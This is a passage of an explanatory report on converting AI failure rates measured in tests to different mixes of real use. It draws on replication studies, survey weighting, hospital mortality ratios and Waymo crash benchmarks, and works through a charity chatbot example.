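Psychologists have run the same experiments at many sites, so it is possible to check directly whether a result from one site holds at another. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, taken from two large replication projects. For every pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they treated one as the source and the other as the target. They estimated the target's result using the source's full results but only the participants' characteristics from the target, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, and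 then compared the estimate with what the target site had found.

Adjusting for these characteristics did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target result. The researchers also built 95% prediction intervals, which contained the target result less than 95% of the time with or without adjustment. Some adjusted intervals did worse than the unadjusted ones because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

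This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to adjust a failure rate by recording who uses a model and for what. The sites were trying to run identical experiments, and two deployments of a chatbot usually differ much more. But basic demographics may not predict much about how people respond to a psychology experiment, whereas the type of task probably predicts a lot about whether a model will fail. Adjusting for task may therefore explain more than adjusting for demographics did, but these studies don't show how much more.

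Jin and colleagues used standard deviations to compare the shift in participants' characteristics with the shift in results that adjustment left unexplained. The unexplained shift was usually smaller. They built intervals by assuming it was never larger, and these contained the target result about 95% of the time in most cases. The intervals were also much narrower than ones based on worst-case assumptions.

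Yang and colleagues apply this idea to the HIV trial. Measured characteristics moved the US estimate by about 3 points, from 13 to 10, so they suppose that unmeasured ones could move it by another 3 in either direction. That gives a range of roughly 7 to 13 points, which includes the trial's original result. The range is a rough guide at best, because Jin and colleagues limit their finding to settings like multi-site replications, where experimenters try to keep everything the same. They warn that it may fail when the recruitment strategy changes, and patients in the HIV trial and its target population were recruited at different stages of the disease.

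For rare failures, the rule also gives very wide ranges. If the share of health questions rises from 10% to 13% for the model with 1 failure per 1,000 coding requests and 10 per 1,000 health questions, the adjusted failure rate is 2.2 per 1,000. The mix has shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, and the unexplained variation in a single request has a standard deviation of about 43 per 1,000, so the rule allows an error of 4.3 per 1,000 either way. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6.5 per 1,000. This range is probably much too wide, since most of the variation in a rare event is chance, but narrowing it would require comparable studies of AI failures across many deployments.

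### Do the conditions hold for AI models?

The hardest condition to meet for an AI model is that similar requests fail equally often where the rate was measured and where it is applied. One obstacle is that users adapt. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites interviews with 16 experts who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. The experts reported that users' starting abilities kept shifting and that some users understood AI much better than others. A programmer who knows that a model sometimes invents functions will look for them, so fewer of its errors will reach the finished software. Two companies could therefore give a model identical tasks and end up with different failure rates. The guidelines recommend treating a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration" rather than about AI in general.

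This problem is smaller if failure means a wrong answer to a fixed prompt, since the user's later behaviour can't affect it. But most people care more about the consequences of a wrong answer, and those depend on what the user does next.

A model's failure rate can change with the wording of a question even when the task is the same. *Position* (2025) tested seven small open models on eight sets of benchmark questions and on 20 natural rewordings of each question. The rewordings systematically raised measured accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. On one benchmark, the smallest Gemma model scored higher than a larger one on the original questions but lower on the reworded ones. The models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the effect may be weaker in today's best models. Still, a stratum such as "arithmetic questions" may contain many wordings with different failure rates,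 and benchmark writers may not phrase questions as users do.

The software around the model can change too. An operator, such as the charity, usually gives the model a system prompt, instructions that come before the user's messages. For agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, developers also build a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and manages the steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats agents' benchmark scores as a mixture of the model's ability, the scaffold's contribution, the difficulty of the tasks, and interactions between them. Because of these interactions, a scaffold may help one model and hinder another, so an analyst can't measure its contribution once and add it to any model's score. The paper estimates each model's ability with the scaffold's contribution removed, which helps in comparing models, but someone choosing a product needs the failure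 rate of the model and scaffold together.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, each of these differences is an arrow from S directly to the failure, unless someone records it and uses it to define the strata. But recording every difference soon makes the overlap condition hard to meet. Suppose a developer sorts requests by 20 topics, 5 languages, 4 levels of user experience and 3 system prompts. That makes 1,200 strata. With 100,000 test requests, each stratum has about 83 on average, and if the model fails once per 1,000 requests, most strata will have no failures. Merging strata would put more data in each but hide differences in failure rates. Aviation has the same difficulty with its finer categories, but it starts with far fewer of them.

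### From 90 prompts to 100,000 queries

It is possible to skip the strata altogether and multiply a benchmark failure rate by the number of queries a service receives. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, does this with 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. The prompts cover 18 risk categories, including fraud, weapons and child sexual abuse, with five prompts in each. Two of the models tested were Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each answered every prompt 100 times at the least random setting, and another AI model judged the answers. The formula for a service is:

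expected failures = number of queries × failure rate

Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%, which gives 19,504 and 7,821 expected failures per 100,000 queries. These figures use the broadest of three definitions of failure, and the comparison changes considerably with the definition:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
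| Also answers that don't clearly refuse a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Broadwater mainly argues that asking a question once or a few times can miss intermittent failures. In a conventional test with three answers per prompt, the models had nearly identical safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989. Under the paper's scoring rules, the labels from the longer test, with 100 answers per prompt, would give average scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. More repetitions give a much better estimate for a single prompt, but the average over all 90 prompts should be about the same with three answers as with 100. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from some difference in how the two tests were scored, not from the extra repetitions.

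Broadwater describes the formula as a first approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. Clustered failures would make the total vary more from day to day without changing its average, so the expected number of failures doesn't require independence. But the formula does require that the service's queries fail as often, on average, as the 90 prompts did. The simplest way to meet this requirement is for the service to receive the same kinds of prompts in the same proportions. Broadwater acknowledges that the rates depend on the conditions tested and leave out users' adaptation, but still gives the headline figures per 100,000 queries without specifying the kind of query.

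For a public chatbot, the requirement is very unlikely to hold. Most of Gemma's failures were answers that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request, which can only happen when somebody makes one. The rate of these failures should therefore be measured per harmful request. If 1% of queries resembled the benchmark and the rest caused no failures, the expected number of failures per 100,000 queries would be about 195 for Gemma and 78 for GPT-OSS, a hundredth of the published figures.

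The models' ranking might also change with a different mix of uses. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its benchmark answers, and Gemma produced none. The benchmark can't show whether GPT-OSS would do the same with ordinary requests. If it did so at the same rate, it would have about 6,100 failures per 100,000 queries, compared with Gemma's 195.

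## How is a measured failure rate converted to a different mix of uses?

The simplest way to convert a failure rate to a new mix of uses is standardisation, which averages the failure rates of the strata, weighting each by its share of the new mix. It works poorly when some strata have little or no data, or when the same stratum covers different things in the test and in use.

### The basic calculation

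Suppose the charity that runs a text service for people in distress finds a developer whose test is broader than the one on coding requests. The test covers 100,000 conversations, and reviewers counted a conversation as a failure if any reply in it was likely to cause somebody serious harm. Before using the numbers, the charity should check that this is the failure it cares about and that it wants a rate per conversation, because reweighting cannot correct for a different definition.

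The next step is to choose strata. The charity can sort its conversations as the developer did, into coding, information and distress. It expects 5% to be coding, from the staff who maintain its website, 65% to be requests for information, such as questions about housing or opening hours, and 30% to involve distress.

| | Test conversations | Failures | Failures per 10,000 | Share of the charity's use | Contribution to the charity's rate |
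|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60,000 | 6 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Information | 38,000 | 19 | 5 | 65% | 3.25 |
| Distress | 2,000 | 40 | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| All | 100,000 | 65 | 6.5 | 100% | 63.3 |

Each figure in the last column is the stratum's failure rate multiplied by its share of the charity's use.

The charity should therefore expect about 63.3 failures per 10,000 conversations, almost ten times the developer's overall rate of 6.5.

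Distress conversations account for 95% of that figure, and the developer's rate for them rests on only 40 failures. The variance of the converted rate is:

variance = sum over strata of target share² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ test conversations in the stratum

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 9.4 per 10,000, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 45 to 82. If the developer had tested 10,000 distress conversations instead of 2,000 and found the same rate, the interval would be about 55 to 72. Testing another million coding conversations would not visibly change the interval.

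This interval does not include uncertainty in the charity's shares. Each percentage point that moves from information to distress adds about 2 failures per 10,000, so a distress share of 35% would give a rate of 73 per 10,000. The charity could estimate its shares by sorting a random sample of past conversations by topic. With a sample of 500, the extra uncertainty would widen the interval only to about 43 to 83. Sorting takes little work because reviewers only need to identify what each conversation is about, not whether it contains a failure. This approach assumes that people will bring the same things to a model as they brought to the charity's volunteers.

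The shares must also describe the right population. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants. Pollsters usually weight a sample to match all adults, but AI use rises with education and falls with age, so that weighting would have made the sample more closely resemble people who don't use AI. Zou instead estimated the make-up of the population of AI users from census data and published adoption rates, and weighted the sample to match.

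### How many strata?

Splitting a stratum helps only if the parts have different failure rates and the target contains them in different proportions from the test. If the model fails equally often in Python and Java, separating them adds work without changing the estimate. The same is true if Java is harder but makes up a third of coding in both the test and the target. The charity should therefore look for splits inside the distress stratum, such as whether someone mentions suicide, but it can't make many because it has only 40 failures to divide among them.

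Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, compared death rates at 146 English hospitals. Their model had more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics such as age, sex and diagnosis, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients. They therefore used a regression to predict each patient's risk of death, then sorted patients into bands of similar risk, with about the same number of deaths in each band. Hospital rankings based on ten bands were almost identical to those based on twenty-five, with a rank correlation of 0.998. With five bands, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.980.

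An AI developer could do the same by predicting each conversation's chance of failure from its topic, language and other features. Bands with equal numbers of failures work well when failures are rare, because every band contains some. But with ten bands, the developer in the example would have only six or seven failures in each, so fewer bands would be better. The method is exact only if all the cases in a band have the same risk, and a regression fitted to the developer's conversations may put the charity's conversations in the wrong bands.

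### Direct and indirect standardisation

The charity's calculation is an example of direct standardisation, which applies a system's own rates to a chosen mix. Indirect standardisation starts from a count of failures in the target and compares it with the number that reference rates would predict for the same mix:

standardised ratio = observed failures ÷ expected failures

Suppose the charity runs a pilot of 10,000 conversations with its usual mix of uses. The developer's rates predict 63.3 failures, and reviewers find 80, so the ratio of observed to predicted failures is 1.26. This is weak evidence of a problem, because chance in the pilot and uncertainty in the developer's rates would together produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six even without a problem.

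The indirect method needs only a total count of failures from the target, so it works even when some strata are tiny, but two of the ratios it produces may not be comparable. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, illustrate this with two invented hospitals that provide the same quality of care. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, while the expected rates are 6% and 2%. Urgent patients make up 20% of admissions at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. On a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected, A scores 136 and B scores 61. Hospital B looks much better only because it has more urgent patients, who die less often than expected at both hospitals. Direct standardisation would give the two hospitals equal scores.

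The distortion can be small. When Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients, no ratio changed by more than 5.5%, and the same hospitals still stood out as unusually good or bad. But the Dutch hospitals were fairly alike. Their urgent shares ranged from 38% to 76%, a factor of two. Two deployments of a chatbot can differ by a much larger factor. The share of distress is 2% for the developer and 30% for the charity, a factor of 15.

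### Weighting each conversation

Another way to do the charity's calculation is to keep all 100,000 test conversations together and count each one more or less heavily. This is reweighting, or importance weighting, and the weight is a density ratio:

weight = how common this kind of conversation is in the target ÷ how common it is in the test

The weight is 5% ÷ 60%, or 0.083, for coding, 1.71 for information and 15 for distress. The weighted failures total 6 × 0.083 + 19 × 1.71 + 40 × 15, or 633 in 100,000, which is the same 63.3 per 10,000 as before.

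Free text may have no strata to count, so the analyst has to estimate the ratio. A common method is to train a classifier to tell test conversations from target ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a conversation a 75% chance of coming from the target, that conversation's weight is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. The conditions for transport still apply. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies AI models that grade other models' answers, cautions that a wrong weighted estimate doesn't by itself show that similar cases had different outcomes in the test and target data, because the estimated weights may be at fault.

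Large weights make an estimate less precise, and statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the example, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100,000 conversations to about 17,800. Zou's weights were much less extreme and reduced 1,999 respondents to an effective sample size of about 1,300.

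Even 17,800 overstates the precision of the charity's estimate. The formula is accurate when failures are about equally common in every stratum, but here they are concentrated in the stratum with the largest weight. The charity would get the same standard error, 9.4 per 10,000, from a random sample of about 7,100 of its own conversations. If it could have reviewers read that many, it would learn its failure rate just as precisely without assuming anything about the developer's test.

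Capping large weights, which analysts sometimes do to make an estimate steadier, would be a bad mistake here. Capping the distress weight at 5 lowers the weighted average to 29 per 10,000, less than half the correct answer, with an interval narrow enough to look reassuring.

### Strata with little data

Suppose the charity wants separate rates for distress conversations in different languages, and one language has 50 test conversations with 3 failures. The raw rate is 6%, but one failure fewer would have made it 4%. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference*, a paper of 2017 on *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment*, remarks that survey analysts often merge sparse cells like this one without any theoretical justification. It describes a compromise called partial pooling, which pulls each stratum's rate towards the average. A simple version is:

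pooled rate = (failures + k × average rate) ÷ (conversations + k)

The less the strata seem to differ, the larger k is. If k is 500 and the average rate is 2%, the estimate for this language falls from 6% to 2.4%. For a language with 1,600 conversations and a raw rate of 1.5%, the estimate would rise only to 1.6%.

Multilevel regression with poststratification applies the same idea to many characteristics at once. The regression estimates a rate for every stratum, drawing on similar strata where there are few data, and the analyst then weights these estimates by the target shares. In the method's best-known success, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues adjusted answers from 345,858 people polled on the Xbox games console before the 2012 US presidential election (*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*). Men made up 93% of the sample, against 47% of voters, and the raw answers pointed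 to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. The researchers divided people by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote into 176,256 strata, with an average of about two respondents each. On the day before the election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The average error across the states and Washington, DC was 2.5 points.

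Adjustment worked much better in the Xbox survey than in the psychology replications, where adjusting for participants' characteristics did not reliably help. A likely reason is that the Xbox researchers knew how people had voted four years earlier, which predicts their next vote unusually well. An AI developer would need information that predicts failures equally well.

Partial pooling improves estimates on average, but it can hide a safety problem in a small group. For example, the model might really fail in 6% of distress conversations in one small language while the pooled estimate is 2.4%. Anyone who uses partial pooling should also look at the raw counts and collect more data wherever those counts are alarming.

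### Missing shares and missing uses

The charity may know what share of its conversations involve each topic and what share are in each language, but not how the two overlap. Suppose the developer's distress conversations failed 150 times per 10,000 in English and 400 times per 10,000 in other languages, and that language did not affect failure rates in the other two strata. The charity knows that 30% of its conversations involve distress and that 20% are in other languages. If topic and language are unrelated, 6% of conversations are both, and the converted rate is again 63.3 per 10,000. But the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of conversations, so the rate could be anywhere from 48 to 98 per 10,000.

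In *Bounding MrP*, Marbach (2026) calculates such ranges for opinion polls, using linear programming to find the lowest and highest estimates that fit the known totals. Pollsters more often assume how the characteristics are related. They may treat them as unrelated, or use raking, which rescales a detailed table from another source until its totals match the target's. Raking the developer's table would assume that topic and language are related in the same way at the charity as in that table. In the Swiss referendums that Marbach studied closely, the ranges were narrow enough to separate areas of higher and lower support without any such assumption. Partial knowledge narrows the ranges further. If the charity is sure that no more than half of its conversations in other languages involve distress, its highest possible rate drops from 98 to 73.

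A use that is missing from the test is harder to account for. Suppose the charity also wants the model to act as an agent, booking appointments and updating records, and that this will be 5% of its use, with the other uses shrinking in proportion. The developer tested no agent tasks. The other 95% contributes 0.95 × 63.3, or about 60 failures per 10,000. Agent tasks could add anywhere from 0, if none fail, to 500, if all do. Without any assumption about agent tasks, the overall failure rate is therefore between about 60 and 560 per 10,000, before allowing for sampling error.

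Leaving out the missing stratum and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 would give the charity 63.3 again, but this assumes that agent tasks fail as often as the other uses do on average. Nicholl and colleagues give an example in which one hospital treats no children, and its death rates for adults and the elderly are 20% higher than another hospital's. If the children's stratum is dropped from its total without rescaling, the hospital appears to be 20% better. Rescaling the weights makes it appear 7% worse, which is closer to the real difference but still understates it.

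A small amount of testing narrows the range much more than rescaling does. If the developer ran 300 representative agent tasks and none failed, the charity could be 95% confident that the failure rate for these tasks was below about 1%. Agent tasks would then add at most 5 per 10,000 to the charity's total, and the range would shrink from 60 to 560 down to roughly 60 to 65.

### Combining predictions and weights

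Expert reviewers are expensive, so developers often have another AI model judge the answers. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use an AI judge's scores for every test item and expert labels for a random few. They compare the judge's average score on the labelled items with its average on all items of the same kind, and use the difference to correct for an unlucky choice of labelled items. The judge's bias appears in both averages, so it cancels out. On eight benchmarks, this made estimates for separate kinds of task between 2.7 and 11 times as efficient. Zhang and colleagues also derive a version weighted to the mix of tasks in deployment, but their experiments don't test it, and it requires the correct density ratio (how common each kind of task is in deployment relative to the test).

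A doubly robust estimator gives some protection against wrong weights. Weighting fails if the density ratio is wrong, and prediction fails if the prediction model is wrong. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that nobody has shown regression with poststratification to be doubly robust, so a bad regression may spoil its answer. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine prediction and weighting so that an error in one can be made good by the other. Their formula is:

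estimate = average over target cases of μ(W, Ŷ) + average over source cases of α × (Y − μ(W, Ŷ))

Y is a human's rating of a model's answer, and W describes the conversation and the person rating it. Ŷ is the rating from an AI judge told to answer as a person with those characteristics would. The function μ predicts the human rating from W and Ŷ. The weight α is the density ratio divided by the probability that someone with those characteristics finishes the rating, or zero if the rating was not finished. Dividing by this probability matters because people may skip the most upsetting conversations.

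To apply the formula to the charity's example, suppose all the ratings are complete, but the prediction model wrongly puts the failure rate in distress conversations at 100 per 10,000 instead of 200. Averaging its predictions over the charity's mix gives 33.3. In the developer's test, distress conversations failed more often than predicted, by 100 per 10,000. They are 2% of the test and have a weight of 15, so the correction is 0.02 × 15 × 100, or 30, and the total is 63.3. If instead the predictions are right but the distress weight is wrongly 5, the prediction errors average zero, so the wrong weight has no effect and the total is still 63.3. If both mistakes occur, the correction is only 10 and the total is 43.3.

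In simulations from *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which studies panels of AI-generated consumers, the 95% intervals from a doubly robust estimator contained the true value 94% of the time when the weights were wrong but the prediction model was correct. When both were wrong, the intervals contained it less than 1% of the time. In Guerdan and colleagues' theory, neither the weights nor the prediction model has to be perfect, because the product of their errors must become small, rather than each error separately, so two fairly good models can be enough.

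Guerdan and colleagues still rely on two of the conditions for transport. One is overlap, and the other, which they call no concept drift, is that similar cases have equal outcomes in the source and the target. If the charity's distress conversations are more dangerous than the developer's in some way that W doesn't record, both models will be wrong in the same direction and the formula can't correct the error.

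They tested the method on one artificial dataset and two built from real conversations, PRISM and DICES. In PRISM, the source conversations were about controversial topics and the target conversations had no set topic. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings of helpfulness. In DICES, people had rated how harmful the answers were. Each source conversation involved one type of harm, and each target conversation involved several. The researchers varied how much the source and target mixes differed, how many ratings were missing and how good the AI judge was. PPI++ and RePPI are existing methods that combine human ratings with AI predictions but ignore sampling bias. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true average.

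| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of source ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, parts of the weight estimated separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The best version clearly beats the methods that ignore sampling bias, though it still falls short of 95% on DICES. The results also depend heavily on how the weight is estimated. Dividing one uncertain estimate by another can produce extreme values, especially with text, and learning the whole weight in one step avoids the division.

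The plain averages were closer to the truth than 0% coverage suggests. On PRISM's 100-point scale, the plain average was off by 1.3 points and the best doubly robust estimate by about 0.5. The old methods' main fault was that their intervals were too narrow to include the true value. Correcting for the mix of uses matters more for rare failures, because a different mix can change the rate tenfold, as it does for the charity. It is also harder than correcting an average rating, because the result would depend on a handful of failures with large weights. The experiments don't cover rare failures, and they weren't designed to show what happens when the assumption of no concept drift is false.

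### The lesson of hospital death rates

Health services have used standardised ratios to compare hospitals for decades, and the arguments about them also apply to AI. In England, a high death rate prompted the regulator to investigate the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, which led to a public inquiry. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) argues that such ratios are a bad way to judge hospitals. Lilford and Pronovost object to treating any gap that remains after adjustment as a difference in quality, since analysts can adjust only for what hospitals measure accurately. They also estimate that only about 1 in 20 hospital deaths is preventable. If so, doubling the normal number of preventable deaths would raise a hospital's ratio only from 100 to about 105. UK ratios vary by about 60%, so most of the variation must have other causes.

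Adjustment can even create a gap where none existed. One way this happens is through what Nicholl called the constant risk fallacy, the assumption that a characteristic carries the same risk everywhere. Two hypothetical hospitals have identical patients, and each has 30 deaths among 1,000 admissions. One records 200 patients as urgent, while the other applies the label more loosely and records 600. If the national death rates are 6% for urgent patients and 2% for the rest, the expected deaths are 28 at the first hospital and 44 at the second. The ratios of actual to expected deaths, multiplied by 100, are then 107 and 68, although the hospitals differ only in how they record patients. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* reports that the link between recorded illnesses and death varied considerably between UK hospitals. Differences in record-keeping and admission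 practices could explain this without any difference in care.

The label "distress" could mislead the charity in the same way. If the developer applied it to anyone who mentioned a bad day, while many of the charity's texters are in immediate danger, 200 failures per 10,000 is too low a rate for them. If their true rate is 400, the charity's overall rate is 123, far outside the interval of 45 to 82. A useful check is to compare the distress rate across the developer's existing customers. If it runs from 100 at one to 400 at another, the charity's overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 123, which reflects the uncertainty better than the statistical interval does.

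Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) defend the ratios in *Monitoring mortality*. They accept that poor record-keeping affects the ratios, but say that the size of the effect is what matters and that one critical paper relied on an extreme example with artificial data. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* supports them with evidence that leaving out patients' other illnesses changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of hospital trusts. Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, argue that the ratios can help identify poor hospitals, as they did at Mid Staffordshire. In the online discussion of *Strengths and weaknesses*, they add that for screening it does not matter whether a hospital scores 118 or 122.

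Lilford and Pronovost reply that an official investigation is itself a punishment, and that other hospitals might have looked just as bad under the same scrutiny. They would rather check directly whether staff follow good practice, such as giving anticoagulants before hip replacements. The charity could similarly check whether the model asks about immediate danger when someone mentions suicide. Reviewers can score that in every such conversation, so they would need far fewer conversations than if they counted rare harms.

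The case for screening is stronger here than it was for hospitals, because the charity is choosing a product and nobody is punished if it wrongly suspects a model. If it can accept at most 10 harmful conversations per 10,000, it should reject this model whether the true rate is 33 or 123. If its limit is 60, the converted rate can't show whether the model is within it, and the charity will have to test the model on conversations like its own.

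## How do driverless-car studies adjust crash rates for where the cars drive?

Driverless taxis drive only within a written operational design domain (ODD), but human drivers aren't restricted to it. To compare their crash rates fairly, researchers have to estimate how often people would crash if they drove where and when the taxis do.

### How an ODD works

An ODD can limit the type of road, speed, weather, time of day and area. Waymo runs the largest US robotaxi service with public mileage data. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in mid-2024 Waymo's ODD included nearly all roads with speed limits up to 50 mph in the areas it served, except freeways and other limited-access roads. The cars drove at all hours, but not when rain, fog or blowing sand exceeded set thresholds.

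The car has to detect when it is about to leave these conditions. It can compare its position with a map of the area, and the service can refuse trips that would cross the boundary. Weather is harder to handle because it can change during a trip. The car can estimate rain and visibility from its sensors, and the operator can watch forecasts and suspend the service.

What happens next depends on the car's level of automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, summarises the levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 3 car prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, may have no one in that seat, so it must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that leaves as little danger as the circumstances allow. Ideally it stops at the roadside, but it may stop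 in the traffic lane if necessary. Such stops can cause crashes, and Waymo's crash figures include collisions in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars.

With Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver has to supervise all the time, and limits on where to use the system may be only recommendations. For years, Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways, but in a small study of Tesla owners, 7% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits below 55 mph.

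### Why raw crash rates mislead

Human crash rates differ a lot between types of road. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses data from a large US study that recorded people's everyday driving. After weighting by age, drivers had 386 crashes serious enough to report to the police per 100 million miles on freeways, and 776 on other roads. About 28% of the miles were on freeways, and the overall rate was 668. An automated car as safe as these drivers on each type of road would have a crash rate 42% below the overall rate if it drove only on freeways, and 16% above it if it never used them.

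Differences in reporting can distort the comparison even more. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, found reports of 372 crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. But companies had to report any physical contact at the time, however slight, while people generally don't call the police about minor damage such as a scratched bumper.

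The three researchers read the reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 64 of the 372 crashes to the police. That gives Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. These judgements are subjective, but Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 203 of the crashes had been worth reporting. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes an earlier study that made no such correction. It compared 42 California crash reports with national figures and concluded that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers.

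### Waymo's human benchmarks

Waymo's own researchers start with police records and traffic estimates for the counties where its taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's online safety data hub continues it.

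Researchers also have to use the same measure for human drivers and Waymo. A human crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and the traffic estimates cover all of those vehicles' miles, while Waymo's figures cover only its own cars. The researchers therefore count crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. Counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad in comparison.

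The next step is to reweight the human crash rates by place, using a method from Chen and colleagues. They divide each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculate a human crash rate for each cell, and weight that rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This is standardisation with map cells as the strata.

Only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles were in cells without a human traffic count. But the cells are fairly large, because police records often give imprecise locations and the traffic data omit many local roads. If Waymo's passengers tend to go to the busier streets within a cell, the method doesn't adjust for that.

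In San Francisco, reweighting raised the human drivers' rate by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, because Waymo drove more in the dense north-east of the city, where people crash more often. The increase was 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. Reweighting made almost no difference to the rate for serious injuries in Los Angeles.

The weights have to change as the service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the quieter Sunset district, so reweighting lowered the human crash rate used for comparison. Keeping those weights after Waymo expanded downtown would have meant comparing its downtown driving with human driving mostly in the Sunset.

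### Adjusting for the time of day

Chen and colleagues also adjusted for time of day in San Francisco, where the county had estimated traffic volume at different hours. In the table, a relative crash rate of 1 is the daily average for human drivers.

| Time | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
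| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Multiplying each relative rate by the corresponding share of Waymo's miles and adding the results gives about 1.08, close to the published 1.07. On this evidence, the hours when Waymo's cars are on the road are only about 7% more dangerous than the hours when the average driver is.

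The last row combines the early evening with the middle of the night. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues obtained more detailed traffic data for four counties. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average at weekends, depending on crash severity. Waymo (2026) reports that the share of its miles driven overnight is four times the average driver's. Adjusting for both place and time raised the human crash rate by 41% to 71%.

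### The latest results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles. The data hub adjusts the human drivers' crash rates for where Waymo's cars drive but not for when. Scanlon and colleagues adjusted for both, using the 127 million miles driven by September 2025.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, adjusted for place | Difference (approximate 95% interval) | Difference at 127 million miles, adjusted for place and time (95% interval) |
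|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% (−79% to −85%) | −82% (−77% to −88%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% (−77% to −85%) | −86% (−80% to −93%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% (−85% to −99%) | −90% (−78% to −100%) |

The approximate intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crash count and assume no error in the human rates. The serious-injury figure is based on three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

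Adjusting for place and time makes Waymo look better, but most of its reduction in injury crashes remains without it. At 127 million miles, the reduction was 82% with the adjustment and would have been between 69% and 75% without it.

Waymo's overall reduction of 82% also depends on its mix of cities. Its injury crash rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles. San Francisco has 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so it has a large influence on the total. A company with Waymo's Los Angeles record and no cars elsewhere would report a reduction of 65%. The overall figure is a fair comparison with people who drive where Waymo does, but, like a hospital's death ratio, it can't be used to rank Waymo against a company with a different mix of cities.

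### Tesla's Autopilot

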